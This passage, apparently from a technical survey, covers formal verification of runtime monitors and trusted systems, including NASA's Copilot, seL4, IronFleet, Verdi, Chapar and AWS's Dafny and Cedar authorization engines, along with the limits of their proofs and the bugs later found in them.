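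The proof also covers only code that Clang produces at its lowest optimization level. At higher levels, Clang may replace an array of length one with a single variable, and CopilotVerifier can then no longer match the buffer to its stream. Engineers can still compile the monitor with more optimization for flight, but they must trust Clang's optimizer to preserve its behaviour. CompCert could remove some of this trust, but in 2023 it did not support many of the processors that Copilot's users need. By the time of the extended report it supported more of them, and the team planned to try it again.

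Floating-point arithmetic is a more serious limitation, because many flight monitors depend on it. SMT solvers handle it poorly and do not support functions such as sine. CopilotVerifier therefore treats each floating-point operation as an uninterpreted function, so the solver can use only the fact that the same inputs always give the same output. It can confirm that the specification and the C program apply the same operations in the same order, but it cannot do the arithmetic. For example, if the thermostat's specification divides 150 by 255 as streams, Clang replaces the division with 0.5882353 at compile time. The solver cannot prove that this number equals the quotient, so the proof fails. An engineer can avoid the problem by doing the division before creating the stream.

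The extended report describes an optional mode that uses standard floating-point arithmetic (IEEE 754). This mode handles some of Clang's changes better, but the verifier stops if the specification contains an operation such as sine. The team wants to combine the two methods by leaving only the unsupported functions uninterpreted.

One of the extended report's new case studies is a monitor that warns when a drone is too close to another aircraft or soon will be. It uses the time $t$ until the two are horizontally closest, which depends on their relative position $\mathbf{s}$ and relative velocity $\mathbf{v}$:

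$$t = -\,\frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}} .$$

For an aircraft 1,000 metres ahead and approaching at 50 metres per second, $t$ is $50{,}000/2{,}500 = 20$ seconds. The monitor compares this and other quantities with thresholds. It needs no ring buffers, because every input comes from outside. The only interesting goal is to prove that the specification and the C code give the warning under the same conditions, which the solver does in less than a second.

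That speed is possible because the solver does not have to interpret the formula. When the relative velocity is close to zero, the specification avoids the division by setting $t$ to 0. If the engineer had forgotten this case, the C program would have lacked it too, and the proof would still have succeeded.

The monitor can also miss a fault in the aircraft that appears and disappears between two samples of its inputs. The proof also does not cover the code that delivers those inputs. NASA's Ogma tool generates this code, which reduces the chance of mistakes, but there is not yet a proof that the generated code is correct.

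### What an auditor receives

By default, a successful run of CopilotVerifier ends with a short message and the number of goals proved. An auditor needs more detail, so the tool can also print every goal with an English description, a formula and the query it sent to the solver. Engineers can arrange this material into an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is fit for its intended use.

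The top-level claim in the case for the thermostat is that the C program can be traced back to its requirements. This rests on the claims that the initial states match and that each step preserves the relation. Those rest on claims about individual buffer positions, such as "accessing slot 0 stays within the array", and ultimately on the solver's queries. The case can also record assumptions, for instance about the functions that switch the heating.

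An auditor can follow the upper levels and see which claim each query supports, but few people could check the queries by reading them. CopilotVerifier works with four solvers, so an auditor could have the proof repeated with a different one. This would guard against a fault in one solver, but not in Crucible or the model of Copilot. Scott and colleagues say that work remains to make the evidence acceptable to auditors, and Goodloe and colleagues say that certification staff need a lot of education about formal verification.

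NASA's software rules set requirements according to what a program does in a NASA system and how critical that system is, so a tool and its output can belong to different classes (see NASA 2024 for an overview). The team develops Copilot under the rules for Class D, which covers research and technology software, while the monitors for critical drone flights must meet the stricter rules for Class C. Checking each monitor helps justify using a Class D generator for Class C software. But the team also develops CopilotVerifier under Class D rules, so its proof does not remove the need for other evidence.

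Copilot monitors have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. One set warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supported its use with CopilotVerifier proofs, random tests for crashes, and measurements of time and memory. Goodloe and colleagues say in the abstract of their talk that they can certify the generated monitors as safety-critical flight software. The extended report is more cautious, saying that Copilot's code has supported Class C missions and calling the verifier an essential piece "towards" an argument for operating at that level.

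Besides the proof, the project needed a full-time development lead, a contractor for documentation, and a development process that links every code change to a documented issue to reach this point. NASA also took almost 18 months to approve the open-source release.

### Rust monitors with annotations for a verifier

A code generator can also write the annotations that a general-purpose verifier needs. Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, built such a generator for Lola, another stream language that inspired Copilot. It produces a Rust monitor with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The verifier Viper then checks the program with an SMT solver, as in a Hoare-logic proof of existing code, except that nobody has to find the invariants by hand.

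As with Copilot, the proof has to connect infinite streams to a small amount of memory. Finkbeiner and colleagues do this with ghost memory, which records every value and exists only for the proof. The main loop invariant requires the values in the monitor's working memory to match the latest entries in the ghost memory. The monitor never reads the ghost memory, so the developers can remove it after verification without changing the monitor's behaviour.

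The generated monitor for a drone's altitude took 6.2 nanoseconds per event, while an interpreter for the same specification took 438. Verification was much slower and less predictable:

| Specification | Result of verification |
|---|---|
| Drone altitude | 20 runs, median 225 seconds, none over 10 minutes |
| Network traffic | 20 runs, median about 15 minutes, longest almost 90 |
| Drone flight phases, after removing division | 4 runs succeeded in 6 to 16 minutes, 2 exceeded three hours, 4 crashed or were inconclusive |

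The original specification for flight phases contained divisions, and Viper could not prove that the denominators were never zero. For example, one line divides by the time between two readings, which is zero if both have the same timestamp. The people who wrote the specification had assumed this would not happen, but the monitor could have crashed if it did.

After the divisions were removed, the check on the same program sometimes passed and sometimes failed to finish, because the solver's search can take a different path on each run. An engineer can rerun the check, but it is hard to tell from an inconclusive run whether the program has a fault or the solver took an unlucky path.

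## seL4 and the bugs found in three other verified systems

The proof for a Copilot monitor assumes that no other code overwrites the monitor's memory. On most computers, the operating system's kernel has to ensure this. The kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undo the protection of every other program. seL4 is a kernel small enough to prove correct. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof in Isabelle that seL4's C code follows a formal specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) write in *seL4* that, to their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

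seL4 is itself a runtime monitor. A program may use a region of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a token stored in the kernel that identifies the object and the permitted operations. When the program makes a request, the kernel looks up the capability and refuses if it is missing.

The kernel can also protect other monitors. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes a system whose untrusted programs have channels only to one trusted program, such as a firewall, so all messages between them must go through it. The untrusted programs also cannot alter the firewall's memory. Schneider had to assume both conditions for his monitors, but here the kernel enforces them.

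### Three layers joined by two proofs

The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but leaves some choices open. For example, its scheduler may run any program that is ready, or none. The executable specification removes the choice by searching queues of ready programs from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code does the same with pointers and tightly packed data.

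The executable specification began as a prototype in the functional language Haskell. Kernel developers could write and run it without learning a proof assistant. They connected it to a hardware simulator, where it ran the same compiled programs as the real kernel would, including part of an existing embedded operating system. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle. An error in this tool could not invalidate the final theorem, because the proofs are about the translated version and the Haskell code is not part of the finished kernel.

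Klein and colleagues rewrote the Haskell code in C by hand instead of compiling it, because Haskell programs need a runtime system much larger than seL4, and its automatic memory management is unsuitable for real-time use. Writing in C also allowed them to optimize the kernel. A message between programs took 224 processor cycles in the optimized C version, compared with 206 in a similar kernel that used handwritten assembly code. The verified code did not yet include this fast path for messages in 2009, but *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a verified one.

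The design proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the code proof shows that the C program refines the executable specification. Both use a relation $R$ between the states of two layers. If $\sigma$ is a state of the more abstract layer and $s$ a state of the more concrete one, the proof must show that

$$R(\sigma,s) \,\wedge\, s \to s' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma':\; \sigma \to \sigma' \,\wedge\, R(\sigma',s').$$

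Refinement requires every step of the concrete layer to match a step that the abstract layer allows. Unlike Copilot's bisimulation, it doesn't require the reverse, since the abstract scheduler allows choices that the real one never makes. A scheduler that never ran any program would also refine the abstract scheduler, but the code proof excludes it because the executable specification requires the kernel to look for a program to run.

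The model lets user programs make any change to memory they can access, so the theorem also covers malicious programs. It uses 32-bit machine arithmetic where the C code does, which avoids the mismatch that hid the overflow in the spending limit. The team made the code proof easier by banning some C features, such as calls through function pointers. They also kept interrupts off for most of the time the kernel runs and had it check for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points.

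### The cost of the first proof

Klein and colleagues give the following figures for the 2009 kernel:

| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated | 3 person-months to set up the translator |
| C code | 8,700 lines, plus 600 of assembly | 2 person-months |
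| Design proof | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Code proof | 55,000 lines | under 3 person-years |

The proofs took about five times as much work as the kernel and its Haskell prototype combined. The team spent another 9 person-years on reusable tools and libraries. They expected that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years including its proof, about twice a standard estimate for writing seL4 without a proof.

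About 80% of the work on the design proof went into invariants, which every kernel operation has to preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching all of memory would be slow, so seL4 keeps a tree of which capabilities came from which others, and only checks whether one capability has any descendants. Several invariants together imply that if that capability has none, no dangerous reference remains.

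It is hard to say how this compares with the cost of conventional certification, because two estimates of that cost differ tenfold. Klein and colleagues use a rule of thumb of \$10,000 per line for a high level of certification, which gives \$87 million for seL4. On its website, Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel, uses \$1,000 per line for the same level, which gives \$8.7 million.

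Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If so, a monitor with a specification a tenth as long would take about a hundredth of the effort to verify.

### Errors found by proof and by use

Student projects and work on a port to another processor had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest. The code proof found another 144, which shows how many errors remained in code that people were already running. These counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because the 16 came from ordinary use rather than a systematic search.

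Most of the 144 bugs were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or changes made in one place but not another. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the design proof had already exposed those. That proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them fixed errors, and the rest made the proof easier.

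### Keeping the proofs up to date

A change to the kernel can invalidate parts of the proof that seem unrelated to it. Klein and colleagues describe three changes that they made during the project:

| Change | Effect on the code | Time to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A call that combines a short sequence of existing calls | one day's work | under a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | changed 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
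| Capabilities that disappear after one reply | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The single-use capabilities took so much work because the kernel had to create and delete them during ordinary messages. Until then, it had created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this. The equivalent for a monitor would be a new rule that changes what the stored state means, rather than one that adds a separate check.

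The effort also grows with the number of supported processors. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, points out that any change to the kernel requires updated proofs for every verified configuration. Heiser says the proofs had grown to well over a million lines by March 2026. Other projects also have to update their proofs when the code changes. In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016) call re-verification inevitable and present techniques for making it easier.

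### Security properties and machine code

The 2009 theorem did not show that the abstract specification was secure. The team later proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, so a program cannot change or learn data without authorization. A monitor that observes a single run cannot enforce confidentiality exactly, but a proof can compare all possible runs of the kernel.

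Refinement alone does not preserve confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets the scheduler pick any waiting program. An implementation that picked program A when a secret bit was 1, and program B when it was 0, would refine the specification and still reveal the bit. The proof must therefore rule out choices that depend on secrets. It covers only information that passes through the kernel's stored data. Trustworthy Systems says it does not cover timing leaks, such as a program learning something from how long an operation takes.

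Another addition deals with seL4's C compiler, GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and might interpret C differently from the Isabelle model. An automatic tool proves that the machine code behaves as the correctness proof assumes the C code does. This is translation validation, as in Copilot, but applied to the C compiler's output. The risk is real, as the July 2026 release of seL4 had to fix an error that GCC 14.2 introduced on RISC-V processors when compiling the call a program uses to give up its turn.

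Researchers have also calculated the longest time any kernel operation can take, which matters for monitors that must respond before a deadline. They first did this for an older Arm processor. That analysis went out of date because Arm stopped publishing instruction timings, so they repeated it for open-source RISC-V designs.

The proofs cover different properties on different processors. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists proofs of correctness, integrity, confidentiality and machine code for one 32-bit Arm board, but only correctness for 64-bit x86 processors. None of the verified configurations covers the start-up code or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. The proofs apply only to a single processor core.

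The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026 Proofcraft completed the missing confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft also proved the C code correct on RISC-V for a version of the kernel that can limit each program's processor time. Heiser had expected the verification of that version to finish in 2027, and its proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress.

### Kernel faults in 2025 and 2026

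Heiser wrote in March 2026 that verification rules out kernel crashes if the proof's assumptions hold. In July the seL4 developers fixed a crash that affected verified configurations on 32-bit Arm in every version up to then. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) explains that a program could request cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, and the whole system crashed. A program needed several specific capabilities to cause the crash, and the two standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 do not give these to components.

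The crash does not contradict the theorem, because the proof assumed that the cache operations were used correctly, and in this case they were not. Klein and colleagues stated this assumption in 2009 and said they relied on ordinary testing for those operations.

The same release fixed a fault in how the kernel switches between programs on Arm processors that run virtual machines. One program's value in a certain register could overwrite another's. The fault also affected verified configurations, since the proofs assume that switching works. In a talk abstract on the new security proofs for 64-bit Arm, Barry (2026) says that virtual machine registers were one of the main difficulties, because their contents can persist after a switch. The proof had to deal with such registers, but it still assumed that the low-level code that saves and restores them is correct.

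The most dangerous fault was in unverified code for x86 processors. A malicious virtual machine, working with the program that managed it, could run any code with full kernel privileges. An earlier release had fixed a crash in another part of the unverified x86 code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports that this bug had been present from version 4 to version 13.

The Foundation says that extending the proofs to the version with time limits uncovered a number of the faults fixed in July. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported several of the problems fixed in that release. Anyone buying a system that uses seL4 therefore needs to ask which configuration it uses and which parts of that configuration the proofs do not cover.

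### A search for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such faults systematically in three research prototypes. All three keep copies of data on several servers so that the service keeps running if one server fails. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Such protocols are hard to implement because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all.

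Verdi and Chapar use OCaml code extracted from servers that were written and proved correct in Coq. Handwritten OCaml connects the extracted code to the network and, in Verdi's case, to the disk. IronFleet's server was written and proved correct in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier relies on an SMT solver. Amazon later used Dafny in production. Some of IronFleet's unverified code is in C#.

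Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, also occurred in the others. They also built a tool that disturbed the running servers by duplicating and reordering messages, interrupting writes to disk and returning false errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
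| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Connection to network, disk and runtime | 0 | 8 | 3 |

The zeros in the first row are the best evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Bug reports for four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in a single year, with at least one in each system. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The result is still plausible, because a mistake in proved code can survive only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

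### Bugs in the connecting code

Verdi's server treated the data from one network read as a client's whole request. When the network delivered a request in pieces, the server crashed trying to interpret the first piece.

Another bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command inside the name of a data item, because the server treated spaces and line breaks as separators even inside names. The server answered both commands, but the client expected one answer. From then on, each request received the answer to the previous command, so a client that asked for item 1 could get the value of item 2.

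Verdi also deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. If a temporary error kept a restarting server from opening the backup, the server treated the backup as missing and continued as if the earlier operations had never happened.

The proof of Chapar's algorithm was valid for a reliable network, but Chapar's connecting code used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A client could then see the reply to a message without seeing the message itself.

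Only one of the 16 bugs occurred in extracted code. When a Verdi server fell behind by more than 500,000 requests, another server had to list everything it had missed. The function that built the list called itself once for each entry, until it ran out of stack memory and the server crashed. The recovering server could then crash the next one in the same way, and eventually bring down the whole service. The function was correct in Coq, where memory has no limit. VeriMon's first version also crashed with a stack overflow under heavy load.

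### Bugs in specifications and verifiers

A client that receives no answer sends its request again, so a server should recognize repeated requests and carry them out only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn the feature off, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter to show any value after one client asked it to count once.

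IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They knew the specification omitted this guarantee, and said the application running on the server could remove duplicates. Both positions are reasonable, but anyone who built a payment service on the server and assumed that "verified" included this guarantee could have charged customers twice. The other specification error was in a test program for Chapar, where a check repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it and therefore always passed.

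Two bugs in IronFleet's verification tools were more alarming because together they let any program pass, even one that asserted that false was true. The package contained incompatible libraries that made the SMT solver crash at startup. The tool that ran the verifier stopped reading the output at "0 errors", just before the line that reported the crash, so it reported success and built the program. A third bug reported success if the user interrupted the verifier. All three were in auxiliary code or error handling, not in the part of the verifier that reasons about programs.

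Fonseca and colleagues turned their tests into a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It includes deliberately wrong programs that the verifier must reject. It also tests specifications by switching off random pieces of the verified program. If the changed program still passes verification, the specification may not require what the missing piece did. In IronFleet, the toolkit searched for a change that disabled the check for repeated requests and still passed verification. For three functions, it needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find one, so developers have to choose carefully where to apply this test.

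### What the bugs mean for extraction and for proving written code

Three systems are too few to compare the routes, and only Verdi stored data on disk, which accounts for three of its bugs. The table does seem to favour IronFleet's route, since none of its bugs were in the connecting code. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and its proof covered details such as whether a message fits into a UDP packet. The developers of Verdi and Chapar extracted correct functions but still had to write the input and output code by hand. Developers of an extracted system can prove more of the connecting code or reuse code that others have tested, and Fonseca and colleagues recommend both.

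The routes expose a project to different tool failures. A bug in an automatic verifier can let a wrong program pass without warning. Extraction avoids the SMT solver, but the generated program runs on OCaml's libraries and runtime, which can also behave unexpectedly. In Chapar, an OCaml library function kept the beginning of a message that was too long to send and attached it to a later message. The receiving server then stored data that no client had sent.

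A verified extractor, such as those from the MetaCoq and CertiCoq projects, would not have prevented any of the 16 bugs, because none of them came from a wrong translation. Verdi's recursive function, for example, would still have run out of stack. Preventing that crash requires a proof about memory use or a test with a very long list.

Experience with CompCert also suggests that the extractor is not the most likely source of errors. CompCert's developers extract it with the standard, unverified tool. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that tested 11 compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. But the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes a passage saying that six CPU-years of testing found no case in which the early 2011 version of CompCert produced wrong code, which was true of no other compiler tested. Those tests would probably have exposed an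 extractor that often made mistakes. A verified extractor would replace this indirect evidence with a proof, but for a small monitor, the code that reads its events probably deserves attention first.

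## Two authorization engines at Amazon

An authorization engine is a runtime monitor that decides whether to allow a request from a person or program, such as a request to read a file or delete a database. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has built two with the help of formal proofs. One controls access to AWS's own services. Engineers wrote it in Dafny, the language used for IronFleet, proved that it meets a specification, and compiled it to Java. The other evaluates access rules written in Cedar, an open-source language that developers can use in their own applications. Cedar's engineers proved theorems about a small model of the engine in the proof assistant Lean, wrote the production code separately in Rust, and test whether the two agree on millions of random inputs.

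Both engines judge each request without remembering earlier ones, although researchers have since added temporal rules to Cedar for language-model agents.

### Forbid overrides permit

Cedar's users write policies that permit or forbid actions. The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy applies to it and no forbid policy does. If $P$ is the set of permit policies, $F$ the set of forbid policies, and $c(q)$ the result of evaluating policy $c$ on request $q$, the rule is

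$$\mathit{allow}(q) \iff (\exists c \in P:\; c(q) = \text{true}) \,\wedge\, \neg(\exists c \in F:\; c(q) = \text{true}).$$

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the example of an online school. One policy permits everyone to take introductory computer science courses, and another forbids users without a premium subscription from taking premium courses. Alice, who has no subscription, may take "Lean 101". If the school adds the course to the premium category, the engine denies her request even though the permit still applies. If the school instead removes the course from computer science, the engine denies her request because no permit applies.

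Policy order makes no difference under this rule, and adding a forbid policy never gives anyone more access. An administrator can therefore block an action without reading all the permits.

Policies that fail to evaluate are more dangerous. Suppose someone writes a forbid policy to stop anyone but the owner from deleting a list, but types `resource.pwner` instead of `resource.owner`. The list has no such attribute, so evaluation ends in an error. The engine ignores policies that end in errors, so this one forbids nothing. Cedar therefore also has a validator, which checks policies against a description of the application's data before anyone uses them and would reject the misspelling.

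AWS's own engine has the same rule, with "deny" and "allow" in place of "forbid" and "permit".

### Recovering a specification from the old AWS engine

The old AWS engine was a Java program about ten years old. More than 200 services together called it a billion times a second. By 2019 its engineers found it hard to be sure that a complex change would not alter a decision for some customer. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how AWS replaced it with a verified engine that makes the same decisions.

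The team first considered proving the Java code correct, but the tools available at the time handled its exceptions and mutable data structures poorly. The tools' specification language was also unsuitable, because the team wanted a specification it could both run and prove theorems about. It decided to write a new engine in Dafny.

No formal specification existed, so the team read the Java code and its documentation and wrote down the behaviour as a set of functions. In early 2020 Dafny could not yet produce the Java code that their test tools needed, so they spent two months writing a temporary version of the specification in Scala. They then ran the old engine and the Scala version on the same random inputs. Policies and requests generated independently would almost never have matched, and both programs would have denied nearly every request without running most of their code, so the team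 wrote input generators by hand to make matches likely. This work took about three person-months and exposed 13 differences, all of which they corrected in the specification.

One function in the specification decides whether a text matches a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`, in which a star stands for any sequence of characters. If $m(p,t)$ means that pattern $p$ matches text $t$, the clause for a star is

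$$m({*}p,\; ct) \;=\; m(p,\; ct) \,\vee\, m({*}p,\; t).$$

The star either matches nothing, or matches the first character $c$ and stays in the pattern to match more. The clause is easy to check by reading, but it can run very slowly. If the pattern is ten stars followed by `b` and the text is twenty copies of `a`, the function reaches about 30 million dead ends before it returns false.

The team also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including that a deny overrides every allow and that two stars in a row match the same texts as one. The lemmas help validate the specification because they connect its functions to statements that customers can read in the documentation.

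Most of the specification still came from an existing program, which, according to the Northeastern course notes, makes accidental features mandatory. For example, the team initially decided to ignore milliseconds when comparing times, since new policies can take seconds to spread across the cloud. But the old engine compared milliseconds, and this changed some real decisions, so the team corrected the specification to match it. The proof that the new engine meets this specification is therefore mainly evidence that it is compatible with the old one. If the old engine wrongly allowed something and no lemma covers the case, the new one probably allows it too.

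### Proving the new engine and compiling it to Java

The production version has roughly one method for each function in the specification, and a proof that each method returns the same value as its function for every input. The method for wildcards has a running time that grows only with the square of the input's length. It takes 220 lines of Dafny, about half of which exist only for the proof and disappear during compilation.

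The development has 11,570 lines of specification and proof and 2,751 lines of implementation. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard libraries behave, and the proof assumes that these descriptions are correct.

Many of the proofs were brittle, meaning they failed after unrelated changes. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team looked for brittle proofs by running Dafny's SMT solver with different random seeds and measuring how much its effort varied. They rewrote the worst ones to rely less on automation. The proofs in the string-handling module grew from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of brittle conditions fell from 41 to 4.

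Dafny's standard compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to read. The engineers who ran the old engine needed to review and debug the new code, but they were not Dafny experts. The team wrote its own compiler for a restricted part of Dafny, which translates the program almost line by line into ordinary-looking Java. To test this compiler, which they did not prove correct, they compared its output with the standard compiler's on random programs and found several bugs. They also used a separate tool to check the Java for errors such as missing values.

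### Comparing the engines on live requests

Throughout 2023 the new engine ran in production as a shadow, receiving real requests while only the old engine's decisions counted. The team began with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased the share to 100%. They found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification rather than by the proofs or the compiler. Besides the milliseconds issue, some involved rare cases of wildcard matching or the representation of Unicode text.

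The eighth version agreed with the old engine on $10^{15}$ requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests per second. AWS switched to it in early 2024 and ran the old engine as the shadow for another month, again finding no differences.

The new engine reduced the time per decision by 65%, averaged over all services. Part of the speedup came simply from rewriting the program, and a careful rewrite in Java might also have helped. But the team continued to optimize the code during shadow testing, proving each change correct before deploying it, and never saw an optimization change a decision.

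Chakarov and colleagues spent four years on the project, dividing their effort evenly among the verified program, the compiler, and testing. An estimate of the work that covered only the specification and proofs would therefore have been too low by a factor of about three.

### Cedar's model and its production code

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called verification-guided development. The developers first write an executable model of each component and prove that it has the properties they want. They then write fast production code by hand and use differential testing to check that it behaves like the model. For parts without a model, such as the policy parser, they test properties of the production code directly.

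The Cedar team wrote its first model in Dafny. According to a design proposal from the project, Dafny's automation worked well for basic security properties of the authorizer but was less suited to the validator, whose proofs had to be very detailed to stay robust. The team moved the model to Lean, where people direct each proof themselves.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
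|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 lines | 681 | none needed |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The model is much smaller than the Rust code because it has no parser, optimizations or detailed error messages. The theorems about the authorizer include that a forbid overrides a permit, and that neither the order of policies nor duplicates affect the decision. Their proofs are short. Most of the proof development is for the theorem that a policy the validator accepts will never cause a type error when the engine evaluates it. According to AWS, the validator proof took 18 person-days.

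The team found four bugs, all in the validator, while working on the proofs. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that every recursive function in the model terminates, and the engineers discovered the bug when they tried to write that proof. Random testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

Testing found 21 more bugs, but fewer than half came from comparing the Rust code with the model:

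| Test | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers give the same decision | 6 |
| Rust and Lean validators give the same verdict | 4 |
| A policy stays the same when printed and read back | 6 |
| A policy stays the same when formatted and read back | 2 |
| Policies that pass the validator cause no type errors | 3 |

Several of the ten differences between Rust and Lean were harmless, such as a function that had two names. In one case, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid IP address. Others could have affected security. For example, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IP addresses, so it could have read 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1, while another program might read it as 10.0.0.1. The bug was in a third-party package, which the team eventually replaced with their own.

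Neither engine can check whether a policy expresses what its author meant. Cedar has tools that help by translating policies into formulas for an SMT solver. They can show, for example, that a new set of policies allows exactly the same requests as the old one. Torlak built a Lean framework for proving such tools correct and used it to verify five of them in one working day, although building the framework took much longer. A demonstration tool based on the framework found possible mistakes in the policies of three of eight example applications.

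### Why the team doesn't deploy the Lean code

Lean can compile the model to C. In differential tests, the Lean authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds and the Rust one took 10. Speed alone is therefore a weak argument against the Lean code. However, the tests do not show that Lean would be faster in production, because random test cases differ from customers' policies and the Rust version does extra work to produce diagnostics.

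Disselkoen and colleagues give other reasons for not using Lean in production. Few developers know Lean, and it lacks many of the libraries that common languages have. An engineer investigating a failure might have to step through generated C and work out which Lean code it came from. C also doesn't protect against memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole. A production version in Lean would still need parsers, error messages, and a proof that it matches the simpler model.

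A compiler that produces readable code solved the debugging problem for the AWS engine, but building it took about a third of a four-year project. A similar compiler for Lean would not have given Cedar more Lean programmers or libraries. Compiler bugs are a less convincing reason to prefer Rust, since Rust's compiler can have them too, although far more people use it and report its bugs. The shortage of Lean programmers and libraries seems to be the best reason for keeping the Lean code out of production.

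Chakarov and colleagues argue that their engine offers more assurance than Cedar because they proved that the implementation meets its specification, while Cedar's team only tested this. They add that both teams rely on an unproved compiler, since Cedar's tests run a compiled version of the Lean model. However, the Dafny compiler poses the greater risk because its mistakes go into the production code. A mistake by Lean's compiler changes only the answers that the Rust code is tested against, and the tests will usually reveal the disagreement.

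### Whether Rust verifiers have caught up

The team could instead have verified the Rust code itself, but in 2024 they judged that the tools were not ready. Rust verifiers could not handle much of the standard library, supported only certain styles of code, and sometimes failed on large programs. Specifications for these verifiers would have been harder to read than the Lean model, and developers might have had to rewrite natural code at each release to make the proofs work.

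Evidence from 2026 weakens several of these objections. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust from Microsoft's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, and experimental additions to it, slightly more code than Cedar had in 2024. Programmers had written the code for speed and use in existing systems, not to make it easy to verify.

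Their tool, Aeneas, translates Rust into Lean functions that have no pointers or changing memory. One of their examples finds the remainder when a number $x$ below 6,658 is divided by 3,329, without using division:

$$\mathit{reduce}(x) = x - 3329 \cdot \left\lfloor \frac{1290168\,x}{2^{32}} \right\rfloor$$

For $x = 5000$, the part in brackets rounds down to 1 and the result is 1,671. The Rust function overwrites $x$ with the result, whereas the Lean function that Aeneas produces returns a new value and treats every possible overflow as a failure. The engineer then proves that the Lean function never fails and always returns the right remainder. The constant 1,290,168 is $2^{32}/3329$ rounded up. If a programmer had rounded it down to 1,290,167, the function would return 3,329 instead of 0 for $x = 3329$, but would still be correct for the other 6,657 inputs. A few random tests would probably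 miss this error, but the proof would fail.

Specifications for this method are ordinary Lean definitions, and Ho and colleagues wrote theirs to match the published standards line by line. Cedar's team could presumably keep its readable model and prove the Rust code against it. Aeneas did not support loops in 2022 and now handles all except a rare kind of nested loop, according to *Corten* (2026), which compares Rust verifiers.

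The remaining obstacles are considerable:

- Aeneas cannot handle concurrency or raw pointers, and has only limited support for code that Rust marks as unsafe. Engineers have to describe such functions by hand and trust the descriptions.
- The SymCrypt work needed 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 for each line of Rust. Language models wrote most of the proofs, which makes this number less daunting than it would have been in 2024.
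- Cryptographic code mostly does arithmetic on arrays and follows detailed published standards. An authorization engine works with strings, sets and nested expressions, so success with one does not guarantee success with the other.

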